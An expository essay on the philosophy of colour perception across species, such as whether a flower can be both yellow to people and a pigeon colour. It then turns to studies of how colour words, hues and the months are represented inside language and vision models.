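Premise 1 is hard to deny without claiming that the pigeon and the person are looking at different flowers. Premise 3 is also hard to deny, because treating the person's colour vision as the correct one would be chauvinism. Favouring the pigeon's, because it sees more kinds of colour, would mean that humans are wrong about the colour of nearly everything.

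The conclusion doesn't follow from premise 3, because the premise is about our reasons and the conclusion is about the flower. The flower might be yellow even if nobody could ever establish that it is. Allen finds this kind of ignorance tolerable when two people disagree about a precise shade of green, since they still agree that the thing is green. A person and a pigeon may not share even a broad description like that, so if the pigeon were right, the person could be wrong about the colour of almost everything.

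That leaves premise 2, which philosophers reject for two quite different reasons.

| Response to the argument | What it implies about the flower | Name of the position |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the conclusion | It has no colour, and all colour experience is mistaken | Eliminativism |
| Deny that the conclusion follows from premise 3 | It has one of the two colours, though perhaps nobody can know which | Objectivism with unknowable colours |
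| Reject premise 2 and make colour a relation to an observer | It is yellow for people and P for pigeons | Relationalism |
| Reject premise 2 and keep colour in the object | It is both yellow and P, whoever is looking | Selectionism |

Relationalists and selectionists agree that the flower can be both yellow and P, so showing that the two colours are compatible does not show that either is mind-independent.

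### Could a flower be both colours?

Premise 2 is less obvious than it seems. If the flower appeared yellow to the person and appeared *not* to be yellow to the pigeon, one of them would have to be wrong. But the pigeon may fail to see yellow without seeing the flower as not yellow. Likewise, the flower does not look P to us, but it does not look as if it lacks P either.

Properties usually exclude each other only if they are of the same kind. A table cannot be both square and round, but it can be square and heavy. Allen makes the idea of a kind more precise by distinguishing determinables, such as red, from their determinates, such as scarlet, which is a specific way of being red. The determinates of a determinable differ along certain dimensions, which for the colours people see are hue, saturation and lightness. Yellow and red exclude each other because they have different values on the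 same dimensions. Allen argues that pigeon colours vary along different dimensions, so yellow and the pigeon colour P do not exclude each other.

His main evidence is that the hue circle is closed and has no gaps, so a new hue cannot fit between two existing ones. Stretching the circle to make room would change how similar the existing hues are to each other. If those similarities are part of what makes each hue what it is, the stretched circle would no longer contain our hues.

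Allen rejects the possible reply that pigeon colours have the three human dimensions and one more. Shapes can be extended in this way, as a quadrilateral has one more side than a triangle and takes one more length to describe, yet nothing can be both. Allen argues that the dimensions of colour are too unlike each other for this. Hue is circular, lightness runs from black to white, and saturation is the strength of a hue, so there is no rule for producing a fourth dimension of the same sort.

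The evidence about pigeons is limited. Allen relies on experiments from 1971 by Wright and Cummings, which suggest that pigeons have a boundary between hues at 540 nanometres, where people have none and see green-yellow. Speakers of two languages may also divide the spectrum in different places, but it would be rash to conclude from this that they see incomparable colours.

Colour blindness is also a problem for the claim that similarities are essential to hues. On the standard account, which Allen accepts for the sake of argument, a red-green colour-blind person sees the same yellow as everyone else but never sees the red and green that yellow resembles to different degrees. Allen answers that yellow can have those relations even if the observer doesn't experience them. But then pigeon colours might also have relations to ours that neither species experiences, and he could not rule out a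 single colour space containing both.

If pigeon colours don't resemble ours, it is unclear why they count as colours. C. L. Hardin, who believes that nothing is coloured, would count an alien quality as a hue only if it could occur in one individual's consciousness alongside a familiar hue and resemble it. Allen can't use that test, so he proposes that a family of properties counts as colours if their appearance is especially sensitive to illumination but the animal perceives them as staying the same when the illumination changes. Bees, fish and pigeons all show signs of this ability, called colour constancy. A difficulty is that pigeons also seem to use ultraviolet light to find directions in the sky, and a direction has no constant surface colour. Allen suggests that such colours may count because they resemble the colours of objects, as a blue sky resembles denim.

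Some objectivists start from whether surfaces match, rather than from comparisons of hue between species. They hold that two surfaces have exactly the same colour only if no relevant observer can tell them apart side by side under any relevant illumination. For example, a flower that looks uniformly yellow to people may have a centre that reflects ultraviolet, so that a bee sees two colours. On this account, the centre and the rim have different specific colours, which are both ways of being yellow but fall into different categories for the bee. The account therefore does not require a choice between the bee's perception and the person's.

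The matching account also explains how two decorators can agree that a repaired patch matches the rest of a wall, in morning light and in lamplight, while one calls the wall blue and the other purple. But it explains what makes two things the same colour better than it explains what makes a colour yellow. Most sceptics accept that surfaces differ in ways we can see, but doubt that those differences have the character of hues.

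### Colours as types of reflectance

Byrne and Hilbert (2003) argue in *Color realism and color science* that colours are types of reflectance, a view they call "probably a minority opinion". The best support for this view comes from colour constancy. A lemon looks yellow at noon and at dusk, and its reflectance stays the same even though the light it sends to the eye changes. Mizrahi (2022) identifies such reasoning as the basis for treating colours as independent of illumination. Lamps and stained glass are coloured too, so in *Color realism redux* Byrne and Hilbert (2003) defend against their critics a version called "productance physicalism", which also covers light that things emit or let through.

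The theory needs *types* of reflectance because of metamers. Suppose one surface reflects 20, 10, 20 and 10% of the light in the imaginary eye's four wavelength bands, and another reflects 10, 20, 10 and 20%. Under a light with 100 units of energy in each band, both surfaces produce a response of 30 in each of the eye's three cone types. If they have the same colour, that colour has to be a type that includes both reflectance curves, because the curves differ. If the energy in the first band doubles, the S cones respond with 50 to the first surface and 40 to the second, so the same eye can tell them apart. Which surfaces belong to the same type therefore depends on the choice of a standard illumination as well as on the cones.

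A surface belongs to its reflectance type whether or not anyone is looking at it. But reflectance curves can be grouped in countless ways, and this grouping is worth mentioning only because of the sensitivities of human cones. Hilbert called his position "anthropocentric realism" in the subtitle of a 1987 book. A pigeon's cones pick out other groupings, and one flower can belong to a human type and a pigeon type at once. Reflectance physicalists can therefore reject premise 2 without relying on Allen's claims about the dimensions of pigeon colour.

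### The comparative argument

In *Ways of coloring*, Thompson, Palacios and Varela (1992) use the variety of animal colour vision to argue against the idea that seeing colours means recovering properties that are already there. Researchers who build computational models of vision often assume that the task of colour vision is to work out surface reflectance. In *Colour vision, evolution, and perceptual content*, Thompson (1995) objects that the colour vision of different animals does not converge on detecting any single type of property. In his view, its biological function is to give an animal categories that it can apply consistently to things under varied conditions. Both the categories and the things they apply to depend on the animal and its way of life.

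Thompson and his co-authors want an explanation of colour that refers both to experience, which objectivists leave out, and to the environment, which subjectivists leave out, so they do not conclude that colour is in the head. They describe vision as guiding an animal's activity in an environment that this activity largely determines. For example, petals have their pigments partly because insects and birds that could see them visited the flowers. If we ask only how accurately a bee detects a flower, we miss the part bees played in producing it.

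That history explains why petals have the reflectance they do, but the reflectance does not depend on bees now, since the petals would reflect the same light if every pollinator died. To show that the flower's colour depends on the animal, Thompson and colleagues must also argue that colour is something other than reflectance.

David Hilbert defended objectivism against the comparative argument in 1992. According to Thompson, he drew on two theories. The first was Mohan Matthen's account of perceptual content, one of the views on which a state represents whatever it has the function of detecting. If this account is right, the states of two animals can both represent reflectance even if their experiences are nothing alike. The second was Roger Shepard's theory of why people have three cone types. He proposed that natural daylight varies in about three ways, so an eye needs three measurements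 to correct for the illumination and recover the colours of surfaces.

Shepard's theory is hard to extend to other animals because squirrels, people and pigeons have different numbers of cone types but live under the same daylight. Matthen's approach accounts better for this variety because it allows each species to detect a different aspect of reflectance. Its weak point is the assumption that colour vision's function is to detect something. A pigeon may use the same set of categories to find seeds and to orient itself by the sky, and it is not obvious that those categories serve to detect any single external property.

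Byrne and Hilbert give a more general answer by comparing an animal to a thermostat. A thermostat responds to temperature only because it contains a part such as a metal strip that bends as it warms, and because somebody has installed it properly. The thermostat needs these things to detect temperature, but they are not part of what temperature is. Likewise, an animal may need a particular habitat and particular cones and brain to detect a property that does not depend on any of them.

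The thermostat example shows that even if detecting colours depends on the animal, it doesn't follow that the colours themselves do. It is weaker evidence that different animals detect the same thing. We know that metal strips, mercury thermometers and electrical sensors all measure temperature because their readings agree once we convert between their scales, and physics explains why. The responses of a bee, a pigeon and a person can't be converted into each other, because each eye discards information that the others keep.

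A thermostat measures temperature and also sorts temperatures into those that call for heating and those that do not. If its owner sets it to 20 degrees, air at 18 degrees is below the line, but only the owner's preference explains why the line is at 20. Yellow seems more like "below 20 degrees" than like temperature. The flower can fall within the category, as Byrne and Hilbert maintain, even though the choice of category reflects the observer, as Thompson maintains. The differences between species therefore do not refute objectivism, but they cast doubt on the idea that human colour categories would matter in a world without human eyes.

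### Colour as a relation

According to Jonathan Cohen's relationalism, a colour is a relation between an object, an observer and the viewing conditions. The flower is yellow for a person in daylight and P for a pigeon in daylight. These colours don't conflict, just as a woman can be both Anna's sister and Ben's aunt.

Cohen's view is attractive because it treats all observers alike. We have no good reason to rank either the pigeon or the person above the other. An eliminativist says both are wrong, and an objectivist may have to accept facts about colour that nobody can discover. Cohen counts both observers as right without needing such facts. He can deal in the same way with disagreements between people, and with cases where an object looks different to the same person under different lights.

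Constancy is harder for Cohen to explain. If half of a mug is in shadow, the two halves look different, but most people would say that the mug is the same colour all over. Cohen argues that they are judging that the shaded half *would* look like the other half in the same light. Allen questions whether this judgement is needed, because we may simply see the mug as uniform in colour and unevenly lit. The two decorators are also a problem. If each is describing how the patch relates to himself, they are making different claims when both say that it matches the wall. Cohen could reply that everyday colour words refer to broad groups of similar observers, but this gives up some of the precision that made the view attractive.

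Allen uses a medical analogy to contrast relationalism with selectionism. The relationalist thinks colours are like patients, who cannot exist without doctors, whereas the selectionist thinks they are like ill people, who can exist where there are no doctors, as long as a doctor could treat them. According to the selectionist, flowers would still have been P even if nothing with a pigeon's eyes had ever evolved.

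Selectionists must accept that objects have a great many colours. Allen limits the number by applying the view only to differences between species, so that two people who disagree about a shade of green cannot both be right. H. H. Price, discussing a similar view in 1932, argued that oddness alone is no objection, since the material world is odd on any theory. Tests on pigeons cannot decide between relationalists and selectionists, because both expect a pigeon to tell the same flowers apart.

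### Unique and mixed hues

The distinction between unique and binary hues is the hardest feature of colour for realists to explain, and it would exist even if all animals had identical eyes. Vision scientists call a red, green, yellow or blue that looks unmixed a unique hue. Most people can find, for example, a yellow that seems to contain no red and no green. Orange, purple and turquoise are binary hues, which look like mixtures of two others, so nobody can find an orange that seems to contain no red and no yellow.

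Nothing obvious in light corresponds to the division between unique and binary hues. Light of a single wavelength looks yellow near 575 nanometres and orange near 600, but the orange light is no more a physical mixture than the yellow light is. In *Color for Philosophers* (1988), Hardin argued that hues are not physical properties of objects, because being unique or binary is essential to a hue and no physical property of objects divides up in that way. He attributed the division to the observer's visual system and concluded that nothing outside it is coloured. He therefore accepts that the flower is neither yellow nor P, but his argument does not depend on the pigeon.

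Byrne and Hilbert reply that we see objects as having amounts of four hue magnitudes: reddishness, greenishness, yellowishness and bluishness. A unique yellow has only yellowishness, while an orange also has reddishness. They identify these magnitudes with aspects of reflectance. In a simplified version, a surface is reddish to the extent that the light it reflects under a standard illumination would stimulate L cones more than M cones, and greenish if the reverse is true. It is yellowish to the extent that the average stimulation of L and M cones would exceed that of S cones, and bluish if S cones would be stimulated more.

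Suppose a surface produces responses of 60 in L, 60 in M and 20 in S. Its red-green value is 60 − 60 = 0 and its yellow-blue value is 60 − 20 = 40, so it is a unique yellow. A surface with responses of 80, 40 and 20 has red-green and yellow-blue values of 40 each, so it is an orange with equal amounts of red and yellow.

This undermines Hardin's claim that no physical property divides into unique and binary cases, because surfaces do have zero or non-zero values on such a formula. But a different formula could put the zeros elsewhere and make orange and turquoise the unmixed hues. The reason to prefer the first formula is that human vision supposedly uses it, which is doubtful. Some cells early in the visual pathway compare the signals of different cone types, but John Mollon and Gabriele Jordan wrote in 1997 that most colour scientists agreed that these cells do not correspond to the red-green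 and yellow-blue processes that the unique hues seem to require.

People with normal vision also disagree about which stimuli are unique hues. Hardin asks what could make one person's choice of unique green correct and everyone else's wrong. In a 2004 paper, Byrne and Hilbert imagine intelligent creatures with built-in thermometers that give slightly different readings. The creatures may never learn which of them is accurate, but one of them could still be. The comparison shows that there could be an unknowable fact about which surface is unique green, but it gives little reason to believe there is one, because temperature has an independent physical scale and, as far as anyone knows, the line between bluish and yellowish green does not.

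In *Are there nontrivial constraints on colour categorization?*, Barbara Saunders and Jaap van Brakel (1997) deny that there is a universal division to explain. They argue that neither studies of colour words nor physiology has established a set of basic hues that all humans share, and that language and experimental methods may make it seem as if there is one. Many languages have a single word for green and blue. Experimenters also tend to build the four hues into their tasks. The study of 36 hues did this, so its ratings could hardly have revealed a different basic set. If Saunders and van Brakel are right, Hardin can no longer claim that the division is essential to hues. But this would give objectivists only limited support, because a division that comes from language still comes from observers.

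The environment may be partly responsible. Michael Webster (2020), in *The Verriest Lecture*, reviews evidence that blue and yellow are tied to prominent features of the natural world. Daylight, for example, varies mainly between yellowish sunlight and bluish skylight. Webster is less sure that the brain treats blue and yellow as primary. If a single red-green comparison determined which stimuli look pure yellow and pure blue, a person with an unusual balance between red and green would choose unusual stimuli for both. Instead, people's choices for the different hues vary independently.

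If blue and yellow do owe their special status to daylight, that status would be a selected feature, because it would correspond to a difference in the world. But that difference would be in the illumination, and Hardin could still say that it is not in the flower. So showing that a feature of colour experience comes from the world is not enough to show that it belongs to the object we see.

### Would an extra cone type bring a new hue?

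If the observer's visual system determines which hues are basic, an observer with an extra cone type might have extra basic hues. Allen thinks it natural to assume that pigeons have two more basic hues than people. They might also see hues that look like mixtures of three others, such as red, green and blue.

The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a man called Fred, who consistently sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups that look the same to everyone else. *Novel Colours* (Thompson, 1992) distinguishes two abilities that might explain this. Fred might have finer sensitivity and see shades of red that other people miss. Or his colour vision might have an additional dimension, letting him see a novel hue that is neither reddish, greenish, yellowish nor bluish. A novel hue would add a whole category of new colours, since it could be pale or vivid, light or dark.

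The real person most like Fred is cDa29, who could tell a pure orange light from every mixture of red and green. Some philosophers argue that she must see a novel hue. They reason that the mixtures run continuously from red through orange and yellow to green, and so contain every familiar hue in that range. Since the orange light looked different to her from all of them, they conclude that its hue must lie outside the series. She also answered quickly, as if the difference were obvious. In an earlier study by Jordan and Mollon (1993), women who rejected similar matches complained that the mixture was the wrong kind of orange. A novel hue would explain why they could not correct it by adding more red or green.

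But the series of mixtures is only a line through colour space, and familiar colours can lie off that line because they are paler, more vivid or slightly bluer. One of the women in the 1993 study said the mixture looked rather pink when she added red, which suggests she could describe the difference in ordinary terms.

cDa29 could reject every match without having a fourth signal in the brain. The test hardly involves the signal from S cones, so if her extra cone type contributed to that signal, she would reject every match but still have three-dimensional colour vision and, quite possibly, see the usual hues.

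Hardin thought that she probably did not see novel hues, and regretted that nobody had asked her what her experience was like. Her answer might not have settled the question, because she presumably learned the word "orange" from the same fruit and paint as everyone else, and would apply it to them whatever they looked like to her.

If cDa29 saw a novel hue next to an ordinary yellow and noticed a resemblance, the new hue would pass Hardin's test for an alien colour. Human hues and at least one other hue would then belong to a single space of colours, which would make it harder for Allen to maintain that the colours different species see are too unlike to exclude each other. If she sees only finer shades of familiar hues, an extra cone type can let an observer distinguish more shades without changing the basic hues. In either case, the orange light and the mixture are physically different,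 so she detects a real difference even if the hue by which she recognises it is peculiar to her.

### What it would take for colours to be added

The animal cases show that different observers pick up different features of light. Bees and hummingbirds respond to differences in ultraviolet light that people miss, and researchers can measure both the light and the behaviour that depends on it. Hardin, Cohen, Allen, and Byrne and Hilbert can all accept these findings.

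The conclusion that observers add colours depends on a further premise, that a colour consists in how it looks, including its place among the other hues, rather than in the external difference that the look responds to. If that is true and nothing outside observers has the structure of the hues, then objects have no colours, even though an observer may be right about every difference between them. Reflectance physicalists reject the premise because they regard the look of yellow as our means of detecting yellow. Comparing more species will not settle this disagreement, because tests on animals show which lights they can tell apart, and both sides can accept the results.

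## Colour in networks trained on photographs and text

Human vision shapes the data in ordinary photographs, so it also influences networks trained on them. Each pixel is stored as three numbers, and the people who defined those numbers based them on human colour matching. Text also reflects human vision, since most people who write about colours are trichromats. If a network arranges colours much as humans do, the arrangement could come from light, from the human vision that shaped the data or from the words people use for colours.

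### How the human eye gets into a photograph

In the 1920s, the British researchers William David Wright and John Guild had a total of 17 volunteers match lights of a single wavelength with mixtures of three primaries. In 1931 the International Commission on Illumination (CIE) combined their results into a "standard observer", a set of three curves over wavelength that are close to weighted sums of the three cone sensitivities. Weighting a light by each of these curves, instead of by the cone sensitivities, gives three totals, X, Y and Z. Engineers later used these totals to define sRGB, the usual colour standard for digital pictures.

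The colour of a lemon goes through five steps on its way into a file:

1. The peel absorbs most short-wavelength light and reflects much of the rest. The light that reaches the camera has a value at every wavelength.
2. Detectors behind red, green and blue filters each add up the light that gets through, as a cone does. Only three numbers remain.
3. The camera's software converts them into estimates of X, Y and Z, say 0.50, 0.52 and 0.10, on a scale where white has a Y of 1.
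4. It converts those totals into amounts of three standard screen primaries. The amount of red is 3.24X − 1.54Y − 0.50Z, or 0.77. Similar sums give 0.50 for green and 0.03 for blue.
5. It applies a curve that reserves more of the available values for dark shades, where people notice small differences, and rounds the results to whole numbers from 0 to 255. The file stores 227, 187 and 46.

A yellow paint that is a metamer of the peel can produce the same three numbers, so any network must respond identically to matching patches of the two. It therefore cannot learn a fourth dimension of colour from such files. It might learn from captions that certain flowers have ultraviolet markings, but it would then be recognising the flower rather than detecting the ultraviolet light.

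Camera filters do not exactly match the standard curves for human colour vision, so a camera merges some lights that people can tell apart and separates some that look the same to them. JPEG compression also reflects human vision. It usually stores colour more coarsely than brightness because people see fine detail mainly in brightness.

### Comparing a network's colours with CIELAB

Equal steps in X, Y and Z do not look equal. In 1976 the CIE introduced CIELAB, a space in which the distance between two colours approximates how different they look. Its coordinates are:

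L* = 116 f(Y/Yₙ) − 16

a* = 500 [f(X/Xₙ) − f(Y/Yₙ)]

b* = 200 [f(Y/Yₙ) − f(Z/Zₙ)]

Xₙ, Yₙ and Zₙ are the totals for white, and f is the cube root, except for very dark colours. L* is lightness, a* runs from green to red, and b* runs from blue to yellow. The lemon's coordinates are about 77, 2 and 71, so it is light, almost neutral between red and green, and strongly yellow. In the original formula, the difference between two colours is the straight-line distance between them, and the smallest difference people can notice is about 2.3.

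Researchers can use representational similarity analysis to compare a network with CIELAB without matching up the axes. They measure the distance between every pair of colours, both in the network's activations and in CIELAB, and check whether the two lists of distances rank the pairs in a similar order. One common score, Kendall's τ, is the share of comparisons on which the lists agree minus the share on which they disagree. It is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

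For networks trained on photographs, a score above zero proves little, because the stored RGB values and the CIELAB coordinates both come from X, Y and Z. Even a network that copied its input would agree with CIELAB to some extent. Text is a harder test because a colour word contains no RGB values.

### Colour words in text-only models

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues tested three early language models that had learned only from text: BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA (*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, 2021). They used a survey in which 51 speakers of American English had named 330 coloured chips. They placed each of the 18 most common colour words at the average position, in the CIELAB colour space, of the chips it named. In one version of the test, they put each word into 366 simple sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and averaged the model's activations.

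In each model's best layer, τ was between 0.13 and 0.33, depending on the model and on how the team presented the words. A τ of 0.25 means the two lists agree on about 62 comparisons in 100, when guessing would give 50. The agreement disappeared when the team shuffled the colours. In BERT, τ rose from 0.08 in the smallest version to 0.24 in the largest. A table of how often colour words occurred near other words reached 0.17 without a neural network, so the dataset accounts for much of this modest agreement.

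Abdou and colleagues also report a much higher figure, about 0.75, from a second analysis. They fitted a linear map from the models' activations to CIELAB, calculated how much of the variation between chips it explained, and subtracted the amount it explained after they had shuffled the chips' colours. This figure is weaker evidence about the models than it seems, because the team made each chip's vector by averaging the vectors of the words people had used for it. Two neighbouring chips that most people called green and a few called turquoise therefore received nearly the same vector, whatever the model had learned about those words. Random vectors for the 18 words would probably have allowed a good fit too. The shuffled control doesn't rule this out, because it also breaks the link between the chips and their names. Simple word counts scored 0.70 to 0.72 on the same test, which fits this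 explanation.

Warm colours matched CIELAB better than cool ones. The team also examined how the match varied with the way colour words are used in text. Colour words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", matched worse, and those that often modify a noun matched better. Frequent use in statements such as "the banana is yellow" made no detectable difference. The models seem to have learned the order of colours from the general contexts in which colour words appear rather than from explicit statements.

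### Colours that occur next to each other in pictures

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, looked for a similar signal in photographs, as part of their case that different networks are converging on one representation. They sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels, no more than four pixels apart, from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. They sorted the RGB values into bins and treated each bin as an arbitrary label, so that the calculation had no information about which bins were similar. For every pair of bins A and B, they calculated the pointwise mutual information:

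PMI(A, B) = log [p(A, B) / (p(A) p(B))]

Here p(A) is how often A occurs, and p(A, B) is how often the two occur together. Suppose two shades each make up 2% of the pixels. If pixels were scattered at random, 0.04% of pixel pairs would combine the two shades. If the real figure is 0.4%, the ratio is 10 and the PMI is about 2.3. Huh and colleagues treated a high PMI as a short distance and had a program arrange the colours in three dimensions to fit those distances.

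They did the same with distances between 20 colour words in two text models. They avoided fitting a linear map because it distorts distances and can easily overfit 20 points. Instead, they rotated and scaled the layouts, displayed them beside CIELAB, and judged that pictures and text yield roughly the same arrangement.

The picture result has a plausible physical cause. Neighbouring pixels usually show the same surface, and its colour changes gradually with the shading, so similar shades occur together. The nearness of similar shades would then be a selected feature. However, shrinking photographs to the size used in CIFAR-10 also blends neighbouring pixels and creates intermediate shades at edges, so some of the smoothness comes from preparing the files. The number of dimensions isn't evidence either way, because the researchers set it to three and RGB values have only three.

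Huh and colleagues also argue mathematically that pictures and text should lead to the same layout, but their argument assumes that neither loses information about the world, and they acknowledge that real observations do lose some. Photographs record metamers as the same colour, and the word "green" covers hundreds of distinguishable shades.

### Newer models and lower scores

In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) tested five newer text-only models and one that also takes images. They used 8,521 practical descriptions, such as "dark green", in ten languages, and 21,364 more fanciful ones, such as "garden's darkest night", in six. Each description came with the colour a person had used it to describe.

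Loyola and colleagues' main score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two tables of similarities between all pairs of colours. It is 1 if the tables have the same pattern and 0 if the patterns are unrelated. On practical English descriptions, the text-only models peaked at about 0.2 and fell to between 0.02 and 0.10 by the last layer. The researchers conclude that the models learn a geometry of colour language rather than of colour perception.

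| | Abdou and colleagues | Loyola and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA | Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5, PaliGemma2 |
| What the models see in training | Text on both sides of a word | Only the text before a word |
| Input | 18 common colour words | Thousands of free descriptions |
| Best match without a fitted map | τ of 0.13 to 0.33 | CKA of about 0.2 |
| Layers with the best match | Varied | Mostly the input layer or the one after it |

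The two results conflict less than they first appear to. The headline 0.75 comes from a fitted map. Without one, both teams found a modest match, although they measured it on different scales (τ and CKA). The inputs also differ. Loyola and colleagues' peak scores were 0.31 to 0.41 for English descriptions that contained a basic colour word and 0.07 to 0.10 for those that did not. The newer models also learn by predicting the next word, so the resemblance between teal and turquoise may be of little use in their last layers.

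According to the abstract, the peak is in intermediate layers, but in the detailed results it is mostly at layer 0 or 1. Layer 0 contains one fixed vector for each word or piece of a word, before the model processes context. "Dark green" and "light green" both include "green", so their average vectors at this layer are similar. People use "green" for similar colours, so naming habits alone produce some agreement with CIELAB.

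The same explanation may apply to the similarity between languages. The layouts for different languages had an average CKA with each other of 0.56 to 0.71 at the input and 0.29 to 0.56 at the output. Spanish and Polish speakers also reuse one word for similar colours, so some of this agreement would exist without any shared geometry in the model. Small samples also tend to raise CKA. When the team cut the English data to 122 descriptions, most of the final-layer scores roughly doubled. Several of the other languages have only a few hundred descriptions, so the gap between agreement across languages and agreement with CIELAB is probably smaller than it looks.

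The models can contain information about colour even if they match CIELAB weakly. Using one layer of Mistral, a linear classifier distinguished descriptions of warm colours from descriptions of cool ones with 96.7% accuracy, though the task has only two categories and the colour word is often enough to choose between them. Loyola and colleagues argue that layers closer to CIELAB also do better on such tasks, but only 12.5% of the 120 correlations they calculated were significant, when about 5% would be by chance.

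### What people born blind know about colour

People who are blind from birth also have to learn how colours are related without seeing them. Abdou and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Saysani and others as evidence that these people have a striking understanding of which colours are similar. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* describes related work in which blind and sighted adults gave almost the same similarity judgements for visual words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse". Blind people must have learned much of this from what sighted people say, so language can convey part of how colours are related.

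Language may convey colour less strongly than sight does. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that early-blind people also think of red as heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* cites an experiment in which most blind participants accurately named the colours of fruit and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them into groups.

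Text-only models resemble those participants in having information about colour that does not organise the whole arrangement. A classifier can extract a colour category from a model's activations even where the distances between activations hardly match the distances between colours in CIELAB. The comparison is limited because a blind person can ask questions and be corrected, while a model has usually processed far more text than anyone could read.

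### Hue rings in models that take pictures and text

Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, studied versions of Qwen, InternVL and Gemma in which a vision encoder turns an image into vectors that a language model processes alongside words. They showed the models squares in 100 hues, evenly spaced on the HSV colour wheel, and averaged the encoder's output for each hue. The averages formed a ring, with the greens bunched together. The layout was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations of at least 0.93.

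The ring itself reveals little, because HSV is a rearrangement of RGB in which hues already form a loop. Any network whose response changes gradually with its input turns that loop into another loop, even before training.

The bunching of the greens is more informative. Savietto and colleagues first attribute it to the language model's vocabulary, in which "green" covers many hues, but their conclusion leaves its origin open. People also see greens on the HSV wheel as bunched. The 30-degree step from orange to yellow spans about 75 units by the original CIELAB formula, while the step from yellowish green to pure green spans about 18. Both steps change the stored RGB values by the same amount, so the unevenness must arise in the network rather than in the test images. The network could have learned it from patterns in the training photographs or from words. Comparing the ring with CIELAB instead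 of HSV would show whether the network bunches the greens more than people do.

The models use these colour directions. In a separate test with six colours, Savietto and colleagues removed the part of the activations that pointed in the "red" direction and added the same amount in the "blue" direction. Qwen then described a red rose as blue. On real photographs, such swaps worked in 85 to 96% of attempts.

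*Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) suggests that a network can develop human-like colour categories without words. The paper compares 11 image encoders with a model of colour naming based on a survey of 2,496 people. In this model, a colour can belong partly to several of 86 categories. Masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of pictures and use no text, matched the model best. Their correlation with it was 0.67, compared with at most 0.58 for the other encoders, five of which had learned from captions. After a statistical correction for CIELAB distance, the figures were 0.47 and 0.28.

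However, the human model calculates its categories from RGB values, and training a network to fill in pixels favours preserving those values. Testing the raw RGB values as if they were an encoder's output would show how much of the match can be obtained without a network.

Captions may have more influence on which colours a network represents than on how it arranges them. Using everyday photographs, Igali and Shamoi could read the foreground object's colour from caption-trained encoders 12 to 14 percentage points more accurately than the background's colour. For masked autoencoders, the gap was at most 2 points. The encoders also differed in training data and in other ways, so captions may not be the only cause.

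### Separating light, the eye and words

The limit of three dimensions is the clearest contribution of the human eye, because the file format imposes it and no change to the network can remove it. Similar shades probably sit near each other mostly because of light and surfaces, since the same pattern appears in pixel counts, which involve neither words nor a trained network. Text-only models learn about colour only through language, which includes whatever the writers learned by seeing. The spacing of hues is harder to attribute, because humans influence both the photographs and the captions.

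Hyperspectral images, which record dozens of narrow wavelength bands for each pixel, would allow a better test. Researchers could produce four datasets from the same scenes: one filtered through the human curves, one through four filters modelled on a bird's cones, one through three filters unlike any animal's, and one with all the bands. They could then train the same architecture on each dataset, without text, and show all the networks the same surfaces. If an arrangement appeared only with the human curves, it would come from the human eye. If it appeared with every set of filters, it would come from the scenes or the learner, and testing an untrained copy of the network would help to tell which.

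Kotani and Ng came close to part of this test with their simulated cortex. They counted its colour dimensions but did not test whether the spacing of hues also changed with the retina. A network trained on every band would probably learn more than three colour dimensions, but far fewer than the number of bands, because the reflectance curves of natural surfaces are smooth.

Adding captions to the hyperspectral images would test the effect of words, but it would also reintroduce the influence of human vision, because people name only differences they can see. A cleaner test would keep the pictures the same and change the language of the captions. Russian has separate basic words for dark blue (*siniy*) and light blue (*goluboi*). If the two blues were further apart in a network trained on Russian captions than in one trained on English captions, the difference would have to come from the language,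 since the light, the camera and the architecture would be identical.

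## The circle of months in language models

Language models represent the months of the year on a circle, in calendar order, with December next to January. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found such circles for months and weekdays in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They also found the years of the twentieth century in order in GPT-2. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) examined the same activations in three dimensions. The years lay in almost perfect order (Kendall's τ of 0.97) on an open curve that ran through all three dimensions, and the months and weekdays lay on bent loops rather than flat circles.

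A language model's circle of months can't come from an ability to do calendar sums, because GPT-2 has the circle but can't do the sums. Engels and colleagues asked the models 144 questions such as what month is four months from January. Llama 3 8B answered 143 correctly and Mistral 125, but GPT-2 answered only 10, which is about what guessing would give.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive both the circle and the curve from how often pairs of words occur near each other.

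### From word counts to a circle

They start with something simpler than a language model: word embeddings, which, like a model's input layer, give each word one fixed list of numbers. Programs such as word2vec learn embeddings by giving similar lists to words that often occur together. Karkada and colleagues summarise the text in a table with one entry for each pair of words:

M(i, j) = [p(i, j) − p(i) p(j)] / ½[p(i, j) + p(i) p(j)]

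Here p(i, j) is how often words i and j occur within 16 words of each other, and p(i) p(j) is how often they would by chance. M is 0 for a pair at chance level and 1 for a pair that occurs together three times as often as by chance. M closely approximates the pointwise mutual information that Huh and colleagues calculated for pixels.

Training then roughly amounts to finding embeddings whose inner products reproduce M. (To get the inner product of two lists, multiply the matching numbers and add the results.) For the months, the derivation has four steps:

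1. Assume that M depends only on the interval between two months. January and February then have the same entry as November and December. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry.
2. Because the months wrap round, each row of the table is the row above it moved one place along, with the last entry returning to the front. Mathematicians call such a table circulant.
3. An eigenvector of a table is a pattern, here one number per month, that the table only rescales when it multiplies it. The scale factor is the eigenvalue. A circulant table replaces each month's number with a weighted sum of all twelve, using the same weights all the way round. If the pattern is a wave, the result is a wave of the same frequency, so the eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves.
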